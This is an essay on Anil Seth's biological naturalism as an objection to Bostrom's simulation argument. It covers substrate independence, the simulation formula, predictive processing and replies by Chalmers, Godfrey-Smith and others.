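# Anil Seth's biological naturalism as an objection to the simulation argument

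## Bostrom's simulation argument and what it assumes about minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, concerns the chance that we live in a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and he argues that if computers cannot be conscious, we cannot be simulations, because we are conscious.

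Seth uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition of consciousness, by which a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Any experience is enough, however dim or simple, such as the taste of coffee. Stones and patients under deep general anaesthesia have no experience, so they are not conscious. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the journal article that sets out Seth's theory, distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. Bostrom doesn't define consciousness, but his talk of "subjective experiences" fits Nagel's definition.

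### The argument and the hypothesis

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. The human species is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary history, or of variations on it.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

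Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman if it has acquired most of the technology that people can already show to be compatible with physical law and with limits on materials and energy. He sets no date for this stage, and the argument works equally well if it is hundreds of thousands of years away. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation that such a civilisation runs of the people and history that came before it.

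If the first two propositions are false, a fair share of civilisations reach the posthuman stage, and a fair share of those each run a great many ancestor-simulations. Simulated people would then vastly outnumber people in unsimulated histories, and we would have no good reason to think we are among the unsimulated minority.

The simulation argument does not establish the simulation hypothesis, which is the claim that we live in a simulation. A reader who is sure that technological civilisations destroy themselves can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, calls the argument "basically sound" and gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability". He declines to name a number, partly because one would suggest more precision than he has. The 2003 paper ends by suggesting that we divide our confidence roughly evenly among the three propositions.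 In 2005 he put the hypothesis at around 20%, according to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a later paper in the journal Analysis. When the philosopher Anthony Brueckner took him to be arguing that we should believe we are simulated, Bostrom (2008), in *The Simulation Argument*, replied that he thought we probably were not. These statements are broadly consistent, since a probability of a fifth or a third is substantial but less than a half.

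### The formula

The numbers depend on computing power, so Bostrom begins there. He cites estimates that simulating one human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The simulators can limit the computation needed for the surrounding world by supplying only what the inhabitants could notice. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and fill in the view through an electron microscope when somebody looks. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers can already describe, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. It could simulate all of that history in one second with about a millionth of its capacity. A posthuman civilisation might own a great many of these machines, so an error of several orders of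 magnitude in the estimates would make little difference.

Bostrom then writes down the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of human-level technological civilisations that survive to the posthuman stage, f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the means to do it, and N is the average number of simulations that such a civilisation runs.

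The 1 in the denominator stands for a civilisation's one real history. Suppose that an average of H real people live in a civilisation before it reaches the posthuman stage. Averaged over all civilisations, including those that die out, each civilisation also produces f_P × f_I × N simulated histories of H people each. Dividing the number of simulated people by the total number of people, real and simulated, cancels H and gives the formula.

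Suppose that one civilisation in ten reaches the posthuman stage (f_P = 0.1), that one in a hundred of those runs ancestor-simulations (f_I = 0.01), and that each of these runs a million (N = 1,000,000). The product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, so there are a thousand simulated histories for every real one, and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. With N still at a million, f_sim would fall to a half only if f_P × f_I were one in a million, and Bostrom expects N to be far larger than that. So either f_P is very close to zero, f_I is very close to zero, or f_sim is very close to one, which are Bostrom's three propositions.

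The step in which H cancels contains a mistake, which Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. The cancellation works only if civilisations that run ancestor-simulations have about as many people in their early history as civilisations that never do. If those that never do had enormously more people, most people could be living unsimulated lives even if the first two propositions were false.

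The first repair to the simulation argument assumes that the populations of civilisations that run simulations and those that don't differ by no more than a factor of a million. This is a mild assumption. About 100 billion people have lived on Earth so far. If simulating civilisations typically have early populations of that size, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion people each to violate the assumption, which at 20 billion people at a time means five million generations. The second repair uses what we know about our place in history. It ranks people by how close their birth falls to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. Any history with enough people contains exactly one person whose rank is one billion, however large its total population. If you hold that rank, you can compare yourself only with the others who hold it, so the size of each civilisation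 doesn't matter. Either repair restores the conclusion, but neither changes the argument's assumption about consciousness.

### From a fraction to a belief about oneself

Knowing that 99.9% of observers live in simulations is one thing, and being 99.9% confident that you are one of them is another. Bostrom connects the two with what he calls a bland indifference principle. Suppose you know what share of the beings with experiences like ours are simulated, and call that share x. If you have no information that makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, then your credence (your degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) that you are in a simulation should be x. In symbols:

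Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

He supports it with an example from genetics. Suppose that x% of the population carries a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, and that the sequence has no effect anyone could notice without a gene test. Before you take the test, you should be x% confident that you carry it. He also supports it with an argument about betting. If almost everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, almost everyone wins.

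The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected that this is too strong. Under a more modest principle, you would be indifferent only among beings whose experiences you could not tell apart from your own. Human experience varies so much, he pointed out in Crooked Timber's *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, that there may be nobody else, simulated or material, with exactly your experiences. The argument therefore leaves open the possibility that every being with your experiences is material, so the modest principle gives you no reason to think you are simulated. The genetic case seems a good answer to this. Carriers of the sequence have different experiences from non-carriers because everyone's experiences differ, but nothing connects those differences with the sequence, so x% is still the right credence.

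Bostrom's principle applies only if you have "no information" about whether you are simulated. It does not cover cases where you can observe something about yourself that original people have and simulated people lack. Consciousness would be an obvious candidate if Seth is right about computers, but whether one can argue from it in this way is a separate question.

### What Bostrom takes as given

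Bostrom states his assumption about minds in a separate short section before he does any arithmetic. He assumes substrate independence, the idea that "mental states can supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". Mental states supervene on a physical system if they cannot differ unless something in the system also differs. The broad class includes brains made of carbon-based cells, and Bostrom thinks it could also include silicon processors that implement the right computational structures and processes.

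Bostrom does not defend substrate-independence in the paper. He remarks that other philosophers have argued for it, grants that it is "not entirely uncontroversial", and takes it as a given. In December 2001, a reader on a mailing list asked whether the indifference principle required such a view of consciousness and whether the paper should say so. Bostrom replied that it did, that he called the view substrate-independence, and that he offered no argument for it; the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) quoted the exchange in his own reply. In his 2008 answer to Brueckner, Bostrom wrote that the assumption "underpins the entire simulation argument". Seth complains in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay of January 2026, that Bostrom takes a strong assumption on board "without examination". He is right that the paper contains no defence of it, but Bostrom did label it clearly, so readers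 who reject it can see where they disagree with the argument.

Bostrom also tries to assume as little as he can. He needs only that a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious, not that this is true in every possible world or by the meanings of the words. His formula counts actual observers, so his argument is unaffected if silicon minds lack experience in some merely possible world with different laws of nature. The familiar objection that a perfect but unconscious copy of a person is conceivable is therefore not enough to refute him. A critic has to maintain that simulated brains would have no experiences in the actual world, which is the kind of objection Seth makes.

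Bostrom assumes that a computer would have subjective experiences if it reproduced the structure of a human brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. He calls this version of the assumption "quite widely accepted". It is weaker than the claim that human-like behaviour is enough for experience. His argument allows that a program could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and still have no experiences.

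Bostrom accepts that chemicals smaller than a synapse, such as neurotransmitters and nerve growth factors, matter to thinking and learning, but he assumes they affect experience only through their direct or indirect influence on the brain's computational activities. If no two experiences can differ without some difference in the firing at synapses, a simulation at the level of synapses includes all the detail that experience depends on. If experience depends on finer detail, the simulators must include it, and by Bostrom's estimates they would still have more computing power than they need.

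Seth defines computational functionalism as the view that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness. By computation he means Turing computation, the rule-governed manipulation of symbols that ordinary digital computers perform. Plain functionalism is the broader view that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and what it does, and some of what a brain does might not be computation.

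Bostrom says that his argument does not need a very strong version of functionalism or computationalism. This is fair in one respect, because he leaves open which computations matter and how finely a simulator must copy them. Yet his weaker claim is still a form of computational functionalism. It addresses the worry that a synapse-level model is too coarse, but not Seth's doubt that computation at any level of detail produces experience. Seth would dispute Bostrom's claim that neurotransmitters affect experience only through their influence on computation.

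One can reject Bostrom's assumption without believing that carbon is special. Seth calls things "substrate flexible" if they can occur in some materials but not in others. He notes that even ordinary computation is substrate flexible in practice, since nobody could build a working computer out of cheese. One could hold that consciousness is also substrate flexible, and perhaps possible in some unfamiliar form of life, but impossible in any digital computer. The simulation argument works only if consciousness is possible in digital computers, or in whatever machines posthumans would use instead.

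The assumption enters the formula through the definition of f_sim, which is a fraction of observers *with human-type experiences*. Summers and Arvan (2021) point out in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that most beings with experiences like ours can be simulated only if simulated beings can have such experiences. If they cannot, an ancestor-simulation adds no observers to the count, however many human figures it contains. In the worked example, there would still be a thousand simulated histories for every real one, but the number of simulated observers would be zero, and so would f_sim.

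In that version of the example, civilisations reach the posthuman stage and run millions of simulations, yet hardly anybody with experiences like ours is simulated. All three propositions could then be false together, so Bostrom could no longer claim that at least one must be true. Bostrom and Kulczycki's definition of an ancestor-simulation can rescue the claim, because it requires simulated brains detailed enough to have conscious experiences. If no simulated brain can have any, nobody will ever run an ancestor-simulation in this sense, and the second proposition is true, though for a reason unrelated to what posthumans want.

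The philosopher David Chalmers gives a tidier version of the argument, summarised in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (Chalmers, 2024). It concludes that either we are probably simulated or there is some "sim blocker", a reason why simulated people like us do not come to outnumber the rest. Extinction, lack of interest and the impossibility of conscious, human-like simulations are all sim blockers. Seth's position is therefore one of the options that Chalmers's version leaves open, whereas it denies the starting point of Bostrom's.

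All this concerns what Chalmers calls pure simulations, in which the inhabitants' brains are part of the program. In a biosim, a biological brain outside the simulation receives sensory input from it, so the brain's owner could be conscious even if no computer ever is. Chalmers thinks the statistical argument mainly supports pure simulations, because they are probably easier to make in large numbers.

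## Why Seth thinks a simulated brain would not be conscious

Seth posted his article as a preprint in December 2024. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints long articles with short commentaries by other researchers, put the accepted manuscript online on 21 April 2025. In January 2026 the magazine Noema published the essay, where Seth makes the same case in plainer words. The journal issue with the commentaries appeared in September 2026; the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wrote on 2 October that the article had come out "last month" (Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness*).

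The article is mainly about whether AI could be conscious. It discusses Bostrom in one sentence, at the end of a passage on people who hope to live forever by uploading their minds. But a simulated brain would be a program on a digital computer, as today's AI systems are, so an argument that digital computation can't produce experience applies to both. Seth's remarks about chatbots don't apply as easily to simulated brains, because a chatbot imitates human conversation, whereas an ancestor-simulation would copy the workings of the brain.

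Seth argues first that computation is probably not enough for consciousness, and then that life is probably necessary for it. He says a reader could accept the first claim without accepting the second. The first claim alone would weaken Bostrom's simulation argument, which depends on computers being able to be conscious.

### Doubts about computation

Seth traces the appeal of computational functionalism to two pieces of mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation using an abstract machine and described a "universal" version that could run any algorithm. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of very simplified neurons could perform logical operations. If the brain is such a network, it is natural to think of it as a computer and of the mind as its software. Seth replies that a computational description of a process can be useful even if the process is not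 a computation, just as astronomers can calculate the orbits of planets that aren't calculating anything. He also notes that researchers often assume the view without defending it. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did so openly in their 2023 review of the prospects for conscious AI, acknowledging that their conclusions depend on it. The assumption may still be true, so Seth needs reasons to doubt it.

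One reason is that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. A program gives the same result on any suitable computer, whatever the chips are made of. In the brain, signalling is mixed up with the work of keeping cells alive. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire partly to stop damaging by-products of their metabolism from building up. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons and drifts freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. She thinks evolution makes such mixing likely because each new function builds on whatever is already there.

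Seth uses these cases mainly against a thought experiment in which silicon parts gradually replace a person's neurons. They pose less of a problem for Bostrom's argument, because his simulators only have to calculate what the nitric oxide would do, not build a silicon neuron that works inside living tissue.

Seth next argues that many biological processes are not Turing computations. A Turing machine works in separate steps, while electromagnetic fields vary continuously and some events in cells are random. Biological processes also depend on timing, whereas in an algorithm only the order of the steps matters. Seth points out that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could simulate the mental history of humankind in a second. A computational functionalist would say that the simulated people would notice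 nothing odd, but if experience depends on the physical timing of brain activity, the change of speed might eliminate it.

Seth uses the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder's example of a device that works without computing, the governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls on the governor swing outwards and close a valve, which slows the engine down. Nothing in the governor measures the speed or calculates a response. Consciousness might likewise depend on what the brain does but not on computation, a position philosophers call non-computational functionalism. Seth grants that digital computers can approximate continuous and random processes. He has shown that consciousness might depend on some of these processes, but not that it does.

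He also draws on "mortal computation", an idea from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Ordinary software is immortal because it outlasts any particular machine. Immortality takes energy, because the hardware must keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1 and every 0 a 0. A mortal computation saves energy by relying on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, and it ends when that hardware does. Adrian Thompson found something similar in the 1990s when he used an evolutionary algorithm to configure chips. Some of the resulting designs depended on the position of components relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room.

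Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal and inseparable from living tissue. He likes this argument because it starts from a computational view of the mind and still gives reason to doubt that AI could be conscious. The argument seems weaker against posthumans. The brain's low energy use suggests that evolution never spent the energy needed to make software separable from hardware, but a civilisation with planet-sized computers could spend it. Seth leaves open whether a digital version of the brain's computation would still be the same computation in the sense that matters for consciousness.

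His last reason concerns levels of description. An engineer can build a bridge without knowing quantum mechanics, because the small-scale details make no difference to whether it stands. A higher-level description is *causally closed* if interventions at that level are enough to determine what happens next at that level, as far as anything does. Designers build computers so that this is true of their software. Seth suspects that it is partly or wholly untrue of brains, and he points to new mathematical measures that could help test this.

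If what happens at the synapses also depends on finer processes, a synapse-by-synapse simulation would drift away from what the real brain would have done. Bostrom's simulators could respond by adding finer detail, which would also answer much of Seth's point that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of. Seth therefore needs an argument that applies however detailed the simulation is.

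### Simulation and instantiation

Seth distinguishes simulating a mechanism from implementing it. Simulating a mechanism means describing it as a Turing computation and running that computation on a digital computer. Implementing it means building something that shares its finer-grained or non-computational features, up to an exact physical copy. Implementing the brain's mechanisms of consciousness at the right level of detail would by definition instantiate consciousness, but simulating them would not necessarily do so.

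Seth's favourite illustration is the weather. "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," he writes, and a more detailed forecast would not change that. Similarly, a simulated stomach does not digest food. Rain and digestion involve particular materials and physical effects that the computer lacks. In general, a simulation of X is an X only if X is itself a computation. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really does divide 91 by 7, because division is a computation.

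Intelligence is often a matter of what a system does, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of reasoning may count as reasoning. Seth accepts that computers play chess, or at least a version of it. He could therefore allow that a simulated physicist makes real discoveries and still deny that she is conscious.

The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like division or more like rain, and the illustration can't settle it. Seth makes a somewhat narrower claim, that a simulated brain is *guaranteed* to be conscious only if computation is sufficient for consciousness. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a detailed enough simulation must be conscious, but it leaves open whether computation is sufficient.

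An obvious retort, which Seth associates with Chalmers and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is that the simulated storm makes nothing outside the simulation wet, but a simulated person standing in it would feel wet. Seth answers in a footnote that this assumes that computation is sufficient for experience. The simulated person can feel wet only if she can feel anything at all, which is what the retort was supposed to show. The footnote seems right about this, but it gives no independent reason to think that she feels nothing.

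In the essay, Seth finds "something of a contradiction" in the hope of uploading one's mind into an extremely detailed simulation of one's brain. If simple networks of neurons captured everything that matters, the extra detail would be unnecessary. People who insist on the detail apparently suspect that something besides Turing computation matters, and a digital simulation cannot supply it. This inference is hasty, since someone may want molecular detail because molecules affect which computations the brain performs. Bostrom allows it for that reason.

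### From perception to metabolism

Seth's positive case starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses. Any difference between the predicted and actual signals, called the *prediction error*, travels up through the brain's perceptual system and corrects the next prediction. The result is a best guess about the causes of the signals, which combines earlier expectations with new evidence roughly as Bayes's rule requires. Seth holds that the contents of conscious perception are these best guesses, and he calls perception a "controlled hallucination". An organism can also reduce the error by acting, which is called active inference. For example, someone who predicts the feel of a cup in their hand can make the prediction true by picking it up.

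The brain also predicts conditions inside the body, such as heart rate and blood oxygen. These predictions serve more to control the body than to discover its state, so a predicted value works as a target, like the setting on a thermostat. The targets can shift to keep the body stable. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, which prevents fainting. Seth connects these different uses of prediction with how experiences feel. Vision presents objects in space, which suits predictions about what is there, while emotions and moods feel good or bad, which suits predictions about how well the body is doing.

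This is the most attractive part of the positive case, because it explains something about experience itself. But it does not yet require life, since Seth concedes that a robot with real energy needs could regulate itself in a similar way. The robot would lack *autopoiesis*, or self-production, a concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell continually rebuilds its own components and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, unlike a car factory, which makes something other than itself. In Seth's view, the work of staying alive extends to individual cells, since every neuron in a predicting brain is also maintaining itself.

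Seth uses the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle to connect cells with perception. An organism survives only in a narrow range of states, so it must resist entropy, the tendency of its states to spread out into disorder. It cannot measure its entropy directly. In principle, each sensory signal *s* has a related quantity called *surprisal*, −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of the signal under the organism's model of its world. A signal with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9. Under certain assumptions, entropy is the long-run average of surprisal.

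Surprisal is usually too hard to calculate as well, so the theory uses an upper limit on it, the *variational free energy* F:

F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's current guess about the causes of its signals is from the best guess its model allows. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal. An organism can lower F by improving its guess, which is perception, or by acting to receive more probable signals. If the probabilities follow bell curves, lowering F amounts to reducing prediction error. On this account, a bacterium staying alive and a person recognising a cup would both be lowering F.

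Metabolism involves free energy in a different sense, the thermodynamic one, which is energy available to do work. Seth wants to connect the two senses. He cites Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so inference takes energy too. He also cites Biswa Sengupta and colleagues, who showed that minimising variational free energy makes an organism more efficient in both its inferences and its use of energy. He suggests that metabolism, self-production and perception all minimise what is "in some physical sense" the same quantity. Landauer's principle alone gives his argument little support, because it applies equally to digital computers.

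Seth acknowledges that this is the disputed part of his theory. He says that researchers still debate what the equivalence between the two kinds of free energy means, and that the free energy principle's larger claims and its relation to autopoiesis remain "much debated". Seth uses these links to argue from self-regulation, which a robot could have, to life. Even Godfrey-Smith (2025), a sympathetic commentator, writes in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* that Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing is "probably a wrong turn".

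Predictive processing also looks like an algorithm, which is awkward for a critic of computational functionalism. Seth answers that living things minimise prediction error through a continuous physical process, and that the algorithms are "pale shadows" of it. This answer also relies on the free energy principle.

### How much the theory excludes

Seth separates two versions of his conclusion. On the epistemic version, we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living systems. He finds this version easier to defend, but it does not undermine Bostrom's argument, because a simulation could copy the living system along with its consciousness. On the ontological version, consciousness itself depends in some stronger way on living material. The objection to the simulation argument requires either the ontological version or the separate doubts about computation.

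Seth also sets out five scenarios for artificial consciousness. He wrote them with AI in mind, but each has a consequence for simulated brains.

| Scenario | What consciousness depends on | Could a digital simulation of a brain be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Naive "along for the ride" | Computation, with consciousness emerging as AI gets smarter | Yes |
| Theory-based computational | Particular computations that designers must build in | Yes, if silicon can perform them |
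| Substrate-dependent computational | Computations that only some materials can perform | Uncertain, since a digital approximation might not be enough |
| Substrate-dependent, weak | Non-computational functions, such as continuous fields or precise timing | No, though some other machine might be |
| Substrate-dependent, strong | The living material itself | No |

Seth rejects the naive scenario as implausible and is "drawn towards" the one in which living material itself matters. Biological naturalism could also be true in either of the other substrate-dependent scenarios, if only living things can perform the necessary computations or functions. But if consciousness needs, say, continuous electrical fields and not life, posthumans might build machines with the right fields and run their ancestors on those. Seth admits that the line between simulation and implementation need not be sharp,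 and such a machine would fall near it.

Seth does not require the living material to be carbon-based, and he declines to say exactly what counts as alive. He also does not think that all living things are conscious. Schwitzgebel reports that when he described a robot that orders and replaces its own parts, Seth replied that a robot able to make its parts from generic materials might be truly autopoietic, but would be "considerably closer to a living system" than any existing machine. Seth says in the essay that simulating a living creature does not create life, so a simulated metabolism would not make a simulated organism alive.

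In the essay, Seth says that he has no "knock-down argument" that life is necessary for consciousness, and that biological naturalism is a minority view. In the article, he writes that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". He still puts some weight on the fact that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is weak evidence, since all those creatures are also made of carbon, and Seth doesn't conclude that carbon is necessary.

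### The *Nature* article

Seth sounded more confident in October 2026, when *Nature* published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, a short piece he wrote with the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) call consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", at least in digital, silicon-based systems, and want researchers to assume by default that AI is not conscious. Seth had earlier written that it was "hard and perhaps impossible" to separate what brains do from what they are, but in a passage that the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell quotes from the new piece, this is "impossible". Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, objects that the three give hardly any evidence for this claim, though he acknowledges that they had little space.

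The three reasons are that intelligence is not consciousness, that computational functionalism is doubtful, and that some theories tie consciousness to its physical substrate. The first uses a definition of intelligence so broad, "doing, or performing functions", that any ability a scientist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming objects that this rules out conscious AI by argument rather than by experiment. His objection is weaker for simulated brains, because both sides can agree about everything a simulation does and still disagree about whether it has experiences.

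The piece adds little to Seth's theory of life, but it brings in a co-author, Tononi, who reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Tononi created integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. Seth explains in his own article that life has no special role in this theory, and that the right structure could be made of anything. Whether a computer was conscious would depend on how its physical parts affect one another, not on what brain its program describes. A simulated brain could therefore be unconscious even if Seth is wrong about life's role in consciousness.

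## From unconscious simulations to the conclusion that we are not simulated

Near the end of his essay in Noema, Seth asks whether our whole universe might already be a simulation, run by our "technologically godlike and genealogically obsessed descendants". He answers by picking out Bostrom's assumption that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. If that assumption is false, he writes, the fact that we are conscious "would rule out" our being in a simulation. He doesn't set out the steps, but there are only three:

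1. No digital simulation is conscious.
2. We are conscious.
3. So we are not digital simulations.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Even Chalmers, who rejects premise 1, accepts the inference. Barta (2024), in *Zombies in the Basement?*, quotes Chalmers granting that if simulations were unconscious, we could dismiss the pure simulation hypothesis "from the start", because we are conscious.

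A critic could make the more modest complaint that Bostrom hasn't given us enough reason to believe his assumption. If so, we lose an argument that we are simulated without gaining one that we aren't. Someone undecided about whether computers can be conscious can make this complaint but can't use the three-step argument, which needs premise 1 to be true. Your confidence in the conclusion should depend on your confidence in premise 1. If you are certain that you are conscious and 80% confident that no digital simulation is, you should be at least 80% confident that you are not a digital simulation.

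Seth's charge that Bostrom adopted his assumption "without examination" belongs with the modest complaint. Bostrom stated the assumption openly but did not include it among his three propositions. Chalmers, in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, calls Bostrom's division between assumptions and possible conclusions "fairly arbitrary". Summers and Arvan say that Bostrom is unjustified in simply assuming substrate independence, because nobody is in a good position to know how likely it is. But if so, nobody is in a good position to know how likely premise 1 is either.

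### How we know that we are conscious

Premise 2 looks like the safer premise, but our saying that we are conscious can't establish it. An accurate simulation of Seth's brain would write the same essay, insist that it was conscious, and conclude that it was not a simulation. If premise 1 is true, both claims would be false. If the argument works for us, it is because we have experiences, such as the pain of a stubbed toe, that the simulated Seth lacks.

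One might object that this difference is useless unless you can tell which case you are in. Chalmers makes this argument against philosophers who hold that seeing a real desk is evidence that we aren't simulated. Suppose you know that nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms. Even if you are looking at a real zebra, you should be 90% confident that it is a hologram. By the same reasoning, if nearly everyone who says "I am conscious" is an unconscious simulation, perhaps you should suspect that you are one too.

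The comparison fails because an unconscious simulation has no experience at all. A person looking at a hologram has the same experience as a person looking at a zebra, so they can't tell from the experience which one they are seeing. Chalmers's rule for dividing one's confidence covers only beings whose experiences are exactly like one's own, so it excludes unconscious figures. Bostrom, who considers simulations in which most of the inhabitants are unconscious "shadow-people", also leaves them out when he asks where most simulated persons live.

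In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers imagines one simulation with a billion conscious people and a million simulations that each have one conscious person and 999,999,999 unconscious ones. The second kind of simulation is a million times more common, but the first contains a thousand times as many conscious people.

The worry has a harder version. Your judgement that you are conscious presumably results from brain activity, which a simulation would copy closely enough to produce the same words. A sceptic can then say that you would have made the judgement whether or not you had any experiences, so it isn't knowledge. Chalmers can largely avoid this problem because he thinks the laws of nature rule out an unconscious being that is functionally identical to a person, although he can't rule one out by reasoning alone. Seth can't avoid it so easily, because if premise 1 is true, a good enough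 simulation could apparently say everything a conscious person says without being conscious.

His best answer is probably that pain gives you a reason to believe you are in pain, whatever a machine might say in similar circumstances. Most people would find this more certain than any theory about when a judgement counts as knowledge. It won't persuade philosophers who deny that consciousness in Nagel's sense exists. Barta gives Daniel Dennett as an example. Dennett would reject both sides' talk of conscious simulations because it assumes this kind of consciousness.

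### Living brains and other hardware

The argument does not rule out the possibility that we are biosims, living brains connected to a simulated world. A biosim could get all three of Seth's steps right and still be living in a simulation. Chalmers relies on this in *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an extract from his book *Reality+* published in *Nautilus*. He admits that consciousness is a harder case than forests, cats or human behaviour, all of which he thinks a computer could simulate convincingly. He therefore sets it aside by imagining that the observer has an ordinary brain. Things would look and feel the same to that observer as they do to someone in an unsimulated world, so being conscious is no evidence that you are not a biosim.

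The word "we" in premise 2 is also a problem, because each of us can be sure only of our own consciousness. Summers and Arvan point out that if simulated brains are unconscious and you are a biosim, everyone around you might be an unconscious digital figure. Seth's argument would then be sound for your friends' brains, if they had brains, but you would be wrong to think that your friends were conscious.

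Whether biosims matter to Bostrom's statistics depends on how many there are. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, argues that they would take too many resources to be numerous, partly because they would have to be fed. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in pods as a source of electricity. He says this makes no sense, since the machines would be using good fuel to get electricity, which is easier to come by. He also thinks that people underestimate how hard it would be to fake bodily experience. A skateboard crash affects sensors all over the body, with jolts, scrapes, tangled limbs and a moment upside down, and convincing visuals would do little to reproduce that. In his view, simulated minds would take few resources only if software can be conscious.

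Chalmers replies by setting biosims aside, since a pure simulation of a hot shower needs only a simulated warm brain. That is reasonable for someone who thinks simulated brains can be conscious. If premise 1 is true, though, only biosims are left to count in the statistical argument, and Chalmers accepts that they are harder to make in large numbers.

Bostrom's formula shows how much the numbers matter. With f_P at 0.1, f_I at 0.01 and a million simulations for each interested civilisation, f_sim was about 99.9%. If each interested civilisation can afford only one simulated history populated by living brains, the calculation becomes:

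f_sim = (0.1 × 0.01 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.01 × 1 + 1) = 0.001/1.001 ≈ 0.1%

At a thousand histories each, f_sim would be a half, so Godfrey-Smith needs biosims to be hard enough to make that the number stays well below that. This seems plausible. On Bostrom's figure of 100 billion people, even one complete history would require growing 100 billion brains. Time seems a bigger obstacle than energy, since brains use very little energy. A planet-sized computer could run a human history in far less than a second, whereas living brains would have to live each life at its normal pace, and nobody can copy a living brain like a file.

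Summers and Arvan add that posthumans would have little reason to connect many brains to a world like ours. People usually want virtual worlds with magic, superpowers and exciting stories, and in most games they can quit when they get bored. A civilisation that had survived long enough to become posthuman would probably also be too morally advanced to imprison people in a simulation. These points seem weaker than the argument from cost because they are guesses about beings very unlike us.

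Simulators might instead use machines that are neither alive nor digital. Seth says in his essay that analogue computers, brain-like "neuromorphic" hardware or synthetic biology might produce consciousness even if standard digital computers can't. An analogue device uses a continuous physical quantity, such as the expansion of mercury in a thermometer. A digital device calculates with numbers that represent such a quantity. If posthumans could make conscious analogue people with few resources, Bostrom's argument would work again with few changes.

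Summers and Arvan doubt that they could. They note that digital computers have largely replaced analogue ones because they are smaller, cheaper and more precise. Existing analogue computers manipulate only a few quantities, such as voltage and frequency. If consciousness depends on many more of a brain's physical properties, the only adequate analogue simulation of a brain might be another brain. Unlike Seth, Summers and Arvan start from panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it is a basic property of matter, and from a related view about qualities such as colours. But the practical problem would be much the same for a biological naturalist, because simulators save less by simulating a brain the more of it they have to reproduce physically.

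### Ten per cent of ten per cent

Godfrey-Smith also doubts that pure simulations would be conscious, for biological reasons similar to Seth's. Chalmers argues that Godfrey-Smith should still take the simulation hypothesis seriously. He says even a sceptic should give a 10% chance to conscious, human-like simulations being possible, and a 10% chance to somebody making many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most human-like beings are simulated. Chalmers himself gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of about 25% or more.

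Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts the first 10% but not the second. Somebody would have to create many billions of people and surroundings detailed enough for all their experiences, such as taking hot showers and inhaling smoke. He thinks the probability of this is far below 1%. He adds that the project's feasibility and the motive for it are connected, because the harder the job is, the more determined the simulators would have to be.

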